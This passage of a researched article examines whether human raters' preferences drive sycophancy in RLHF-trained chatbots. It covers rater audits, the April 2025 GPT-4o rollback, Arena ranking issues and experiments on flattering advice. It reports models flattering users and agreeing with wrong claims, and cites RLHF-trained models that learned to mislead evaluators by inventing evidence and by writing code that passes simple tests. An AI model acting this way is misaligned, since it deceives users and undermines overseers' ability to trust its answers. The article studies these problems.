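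Anthropic's advanced instructions told workers that the chatbot often failed to help because it was indirect, and gave a needless question about someone's pets as an example. Workers who marked such questions down were following instructions, so the first two rows don't necessarily show impatience. The red-teaming task, in which workers had to identify the more harmful reply, probably explains much of the third row.

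The result for uncertainty is harder to explain by the instructions, which included praise for appropriate humility. Uncertain replies may have been less useful, or raters may have preferred confident inventions that they hadn't checked. In an example of where this can lead, Bai and colleagues wrote two replies to a question about US presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and one giving a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher.

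Movva and colleagues warn that their features may not have caused anyone's choice. In another dataset, Community Alignment, replies that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. This may not mean that the raters disliked environmentalism, since three quarters of them placed themselves on the left or in the centre, and the examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant. A developer may be able to fix the data knowing only the feature, but inferring the motive takes more evidence.

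Some raters in the same dataset explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the features present in the pair 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that were absent. So the features often correspond to reasons that raters recognize, though the explanations include only the reasons raters were willing to give.

### Agreement with true and false claims

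The newest audit is Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 test examples, the model's grades matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

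In 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The two replies were equally agreeable in the other 39.6%. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, though the difference depended on the claim.

| The user's claim | More agreeable minus less agreeable |
|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 points |
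| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 points |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 points |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 points |

The figure in the last row is lower than the others, which suggests that many raters rewarded agreement because they thought the user was right, rather than because they enjoyed agreement regardless of its merits. The preference for agreement also shrank as the stakes rose, from 12.5 points for claims of little consequence to 2.9 points for serious ones, which is consistent with raters trying to be responsible.

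The pattern differs in other datasets. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was 23.4 points among public votes on Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Those datasets differed in their people, prompts, replies and incentives, so we can't tell from the contrast which of these matters.

If raters repeatedly prefer responses that agree with the user, mostly when the user's claim is valid, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement in general. A language model trained with that reward model would then flatter people even though the raters had judged correctly.

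Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for sources of sycophancy other than raters. In one experiment, they trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions downplayed them. In another, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. So sycophancy in a recent chatbot is weak evidence about the people who rated its answers.

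### Confident answers and missed errors

Two experiments examined errors that raters fail to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and collected 1,500 answers in these and other styles. Separate groups of Prolific workers scored the answers for quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

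The workers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answer was assertive. The workers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

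The workers probably weren't grossly inattentive. Earlier in the study, the researchers included answers to the wrong question, and workers rated them below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But a worker can spot such an answer at a glance, while checking a fact takes minutes. The workers may have relied on tone to save effort, or because they lacked the knowledge to check the facts. Hosking and colleagues varied neither pay nor time, so they can't tell which. They also did the expert marking themselves, knowing their own hypothesis.

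Their evidence about training is only preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models and measured the effect on people directly. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the reading task and ten to judge the program. The training reward came from three other sources, not from these evaluators' judgements.

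| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people judging without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

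Training barely improved the models' actual correctness. Evaluators reported that the trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators had a financial reason to judge correctly. In the reading task, a correct judgement paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so the rise in errors in the first row cost them about 23 cents per judgement. But the passages were about 3,700 words long, which normally takes about 15 minutes to read. With only three minutes, even a diligent evaluator had to rely on the model's argument. All of the evaluators worked under this limit, so it isn't clear how much more time would have helped.

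Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators became confident in wrong judgements, but the bonus for the programming task rewarded them for appearing certain. It paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure", so someone with no idea could expect $5 by guessing confidently. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they advise caution in reading the confidence ratings. The same bonus scheme applied before and after training, however, so it can't by itself explain why errors increased.

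In the first row, the people whose judgements trained the reward model were told to do their best without a time limit, yet the trained model still misled people. In the third row, no person labelled anything, although the researchers chose the two tests to imitate the quick checks their evaluators had made in a pilot study before training. So this kind of harm can arise without hurried or self-interested raters, as long as the reward misses some errors and the model learns to make them during training.

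### Telling the explanations apart

Raters who like agreement, read too fast or don't know the facts could all produce the same pattern in a dataset. Suppose the flattering answer in the earlier example agrees with a user's factual mistake. The fifth of raters who always choose it raise its share from 45% to 56%, whatever their reason. Researchers can tell these reasons apart only by changing the conditions, as this table of predictions shows.

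| Condition | They like being agreed with | They read too fast | They don't know the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating their own conversation, quickly | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Rating a stranger's conversation, quickly | 45% | 56% | 56% |
| Rating their own conversation, with plenty of time but no browser | 56% | 45% | 56% |
| Rating their own conversation, with the correct fact on screen | 56% | 45% | 45% |

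Sharma and colleagues tested only raters who had not taken part in the conversation, and Wen and colleagues tested only raters short of time, so each experiment lacks a necessary comparison group. A developer could run all four conditions on the same pairs. With one pair per person, about 320 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 45%. Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because a rater who enjoys agreement may enjoy it less after seeing on the screen that she was wrong.

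## Unpaid raters: ChatGPT's thumbs-up and public chatbot votes

People who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT rate their own conversations, without pay, guidelines or a reviewer. They can't lose a job by rating badly, and they gain nothing by guessing what the developer wants. If paid raters favour flattery mainly because of pay and fear of losing work, ChatGPT users should favour it less. In April 2025 OpenAI added these users' ratings to the rewards it used to train ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

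### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, in April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company released the new version of GPT-4o over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

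About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version praised them and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

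An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward puts a flattering answer 0.20 below a plainer one, while 60% of users' ratings favour the flattering answer, a gap of +0.41. If the developer gives users' ratings a weight of *w* and the main reward a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined gap is

$$-0.20\,(1-w) + 0.41\,w$$

This turns positive once *w* passes 0.33, so users' ratings can reverse the order while supplying only a third of the reward. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

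The timing of feedback probably matters too. If ChatGPT praises a bad business plan, the user may click thumbs-up right away and find out only months later that the plan was bad. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The thumbs-up button plausibly contributed to the shift in the model's behavior, but the evidence is incomplete. The same update changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI could settle the question by training one copy of the model with the thumbs ratings and one without, but it has published no such comparison, and the results would not show why people clicked.

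### Why the tests missed it

Before launching the new version, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

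The trial with users had the same weakness as the training. If a model has learned to get thumbs-up clicks through flattery, a test that counts those clicks will record the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

Users differ in whether they want praise from a chatbot. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to flattery and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise irritating, and some had tested the chatbot by proposing ideas they knew were bad. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. People who post about flattery are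 not typical users, so the study can't show how common each view is. The same person may also enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, which a rating of a single answer would not show.

### How public votes become a ranking

Other unpaid raters vote on Arena, a public website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. She can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes.

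Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* how the site turns votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but gives one score to each model instead of each answer. If model A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the two models' scores differ by 0.41 in each pair. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

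By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, an average of fewer than three each. The site attracted them with free access to more than 50 models, and voting rose when it added new ones, which suggests that many came out of curiosity. But *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found no study of what motivates a typical voter.

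Arena's *FAQ* tells voters that their votes "directly shape the model rankings", so they know what their ratings affect, which many contractors don't. Someone who wants one company to win therefore knows that voting for its models can help. Hiding the models' names makes favoring a company harder, though not impossible.

### Careless and partisan votes

Zhao and colleagues simulated both kinds of bad vote in a public set of about 55,000 votes. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking. When 10% of the votes instead went to a chosen model regardless of its answers, all three models rose at least four places.

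Random votes shouldn't change the order on average, so the five-place moves probably happened by chance among models with nearly equal scores. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so each model's rank depended on few votes.

Zhao and colleagues also asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.27. So a site that discarded voters for disagreeing with others would lose many careful voters along with the careless ones.

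A handful of votes can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

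A careless vote does the most harm when one answer is plainly better, because each vote moves a model's score roughly in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A model with a 95% chance of winning loses almost twice as much from a defeat (0.95) as one with an even chance (0.50).

The two votes were the ones whose removal had the most effect, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the leading models were nearly tied. In MT-bench, a smaller test in which experts judged the answers, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change the winner. Experts may vote more reliably, but MT-bench's designers also chose questions to separate good models from bad ones.

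*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the site's defenses, which include bot detection and limits on how often one internet address can vote. The site has also developed a way to compare each voter's record with past votes on the same models. This could expose someone who votes unlike everyone else, but it wouldn't flag a taste that most voters share.

### Voters who become harder to please

Honest voters can also change their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

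Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations. Voters may also have learned to spot more mistakes or begun to ask harder questions, although harshness still rose after the researchers controlled for the type and difficulty of the request. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

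This matters for ChatGPT's buttons because a thumbs-down is more like a "both are bad" vote than a choice between two answers. A developer who pools clicks from different months may treat an old answer as better than a new one only because people expected less when they judged the old one. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models judged in the same month.

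### When developers aim for votes

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in LMArena's ranking. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. The site had already found in August 2024 that controlling for length and formatting changed its ranking.

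Developers can also test several versions privately and release the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 versions. Some of the winner's lead is luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a typical error of 10 points, the top scorer would look about 20 points better than it was.

Arena replied that every company could test multiple versions. It estimated the advantage from doing so at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrank as new votes arrived. It promised to mark some scores as provisional and to list retired models. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena treats the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after release. Arena also removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested.

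These rules make the ranking a more accurate record of what voters like, but they don't address whether developers should try to satisfy those preferences. The Decoder reported that the site's operators said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true when voters prefer a clearer layout, but less so when they prefer flattery. In the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims far more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

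Votes are now also used to train models directly. In October 2026, Arena described using 5 million of them to train image generators, one of which reached second place in Arena's own ranking. Someone who votes out of curiosity may therefore be training a model without having thought about it.

### People who rated flattering advice highly

Clicks and votes don't measure whether a flattering answer was good for the person who chose it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether such answers were good for them.

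In the first two studies, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each read one reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, people described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot and exchanged eight messages with it. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The table shows how much the supportive reply changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

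| What people rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more, and called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. This suggests that many sincerely thought the supportive chatbot was right and did not see themselves as choosing flattery over honesty.

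The spread of the ratings in the third experiment implies that a random person from the supportive group would rate quality higher than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. If preference labels split the same way, the reward gap would be 0.36. With the penalty of 0.2 used in the first section's table, the trained model would give the supportive answer 86% of the time. Real labels might differ, because nobody in these experiments saw both replies, and flattery may be easier to notice next to a franker answer.

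The experiments compared supportive replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies, partly because readers often took them as approval. Some people may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it was unfair. This is a particular concern in the third experiment, where the critical chatbot condemned everyone and no outsider had judged who was right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people like bad advice, since Reddit users had at least agreed on who was at fault.

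### Warning people about flattery

If people mistake flattery for an objective opinion, a warning might help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a supportive chatbot. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

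Telling people they were talking to an AI made no clear difference. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and slightly reduced people's wish to use it again. Only the strongest warning clearly lowered the quality rating, by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither warning clearly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

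Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The difference between these effects is smaller than that suggests. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only slightly more, 0.11. The data can't rule out a true reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right.

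The small change in quality scores matters more to a developer who collects ratings. In the earlier experiment on people's own conflicts, supportive responses raised the quality rating by about a third of a standard deviation. The strongest warning would cancel less than half of that, so ratings from users who saw it would probably still favour flattery.

### Users and contractors on the same answers

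The people in these experiments did earn money, but it gave them no reason to prefer flattery. Two of the experiments paid $2.50 for 12 minutes and $4 for 20, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Together, these experiments and the GPT-4o update make it unlikely that paying raters causes labels to favour flattery. Pay may even help if a developer uses it to make raters follow a standard that users would not apply themselves. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily had instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and a reviewer could check whether they complied.

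A user also has a personal stake that a contractor lacks, but the experiments provide little evidence that this stake increases the preference for flattery. If a chatbot tells a user that she was right to stop speaking to her sister, she may feel proud or ashamed in a way that a contractor reading the same reply would not. Yet people rated supportive replies more highly in imagined disputes too, and the effect was no smaller than in their own. However, the people imagining a dispute had been asked to put themselves in the other person's place, which a contractor need not do, and they read a single reply instead of holding a conversation.

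No published study appears to have compared ordinary users with contractors on the same answers. The closest data come from Chiang and colleagues, who asked experts to judge some of the answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. Users and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 79% to 90%. These figures cover preferences in general, and the experts were not applying a developer's rule against flattery.

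A developer could separate the effect of instructions from that of a personal stake by collecting three sets of ratings for the same conversations, with the users' consent. The users would rate the answers first, then one group of contractors would choose the answers they would want for themselves and another would follow the developer's guidelines. Suppose the users preferred the flattering answer 56% of the time, the first group of contractors 50% and the second 40%. The guidelines would account for the 10-point gap between the two groups of contractors. The 6-point gap between the users and the first group would come from other differences between users and contractors, including the personal stake and the pay. Paying a random half of the users would help separate those two effects.
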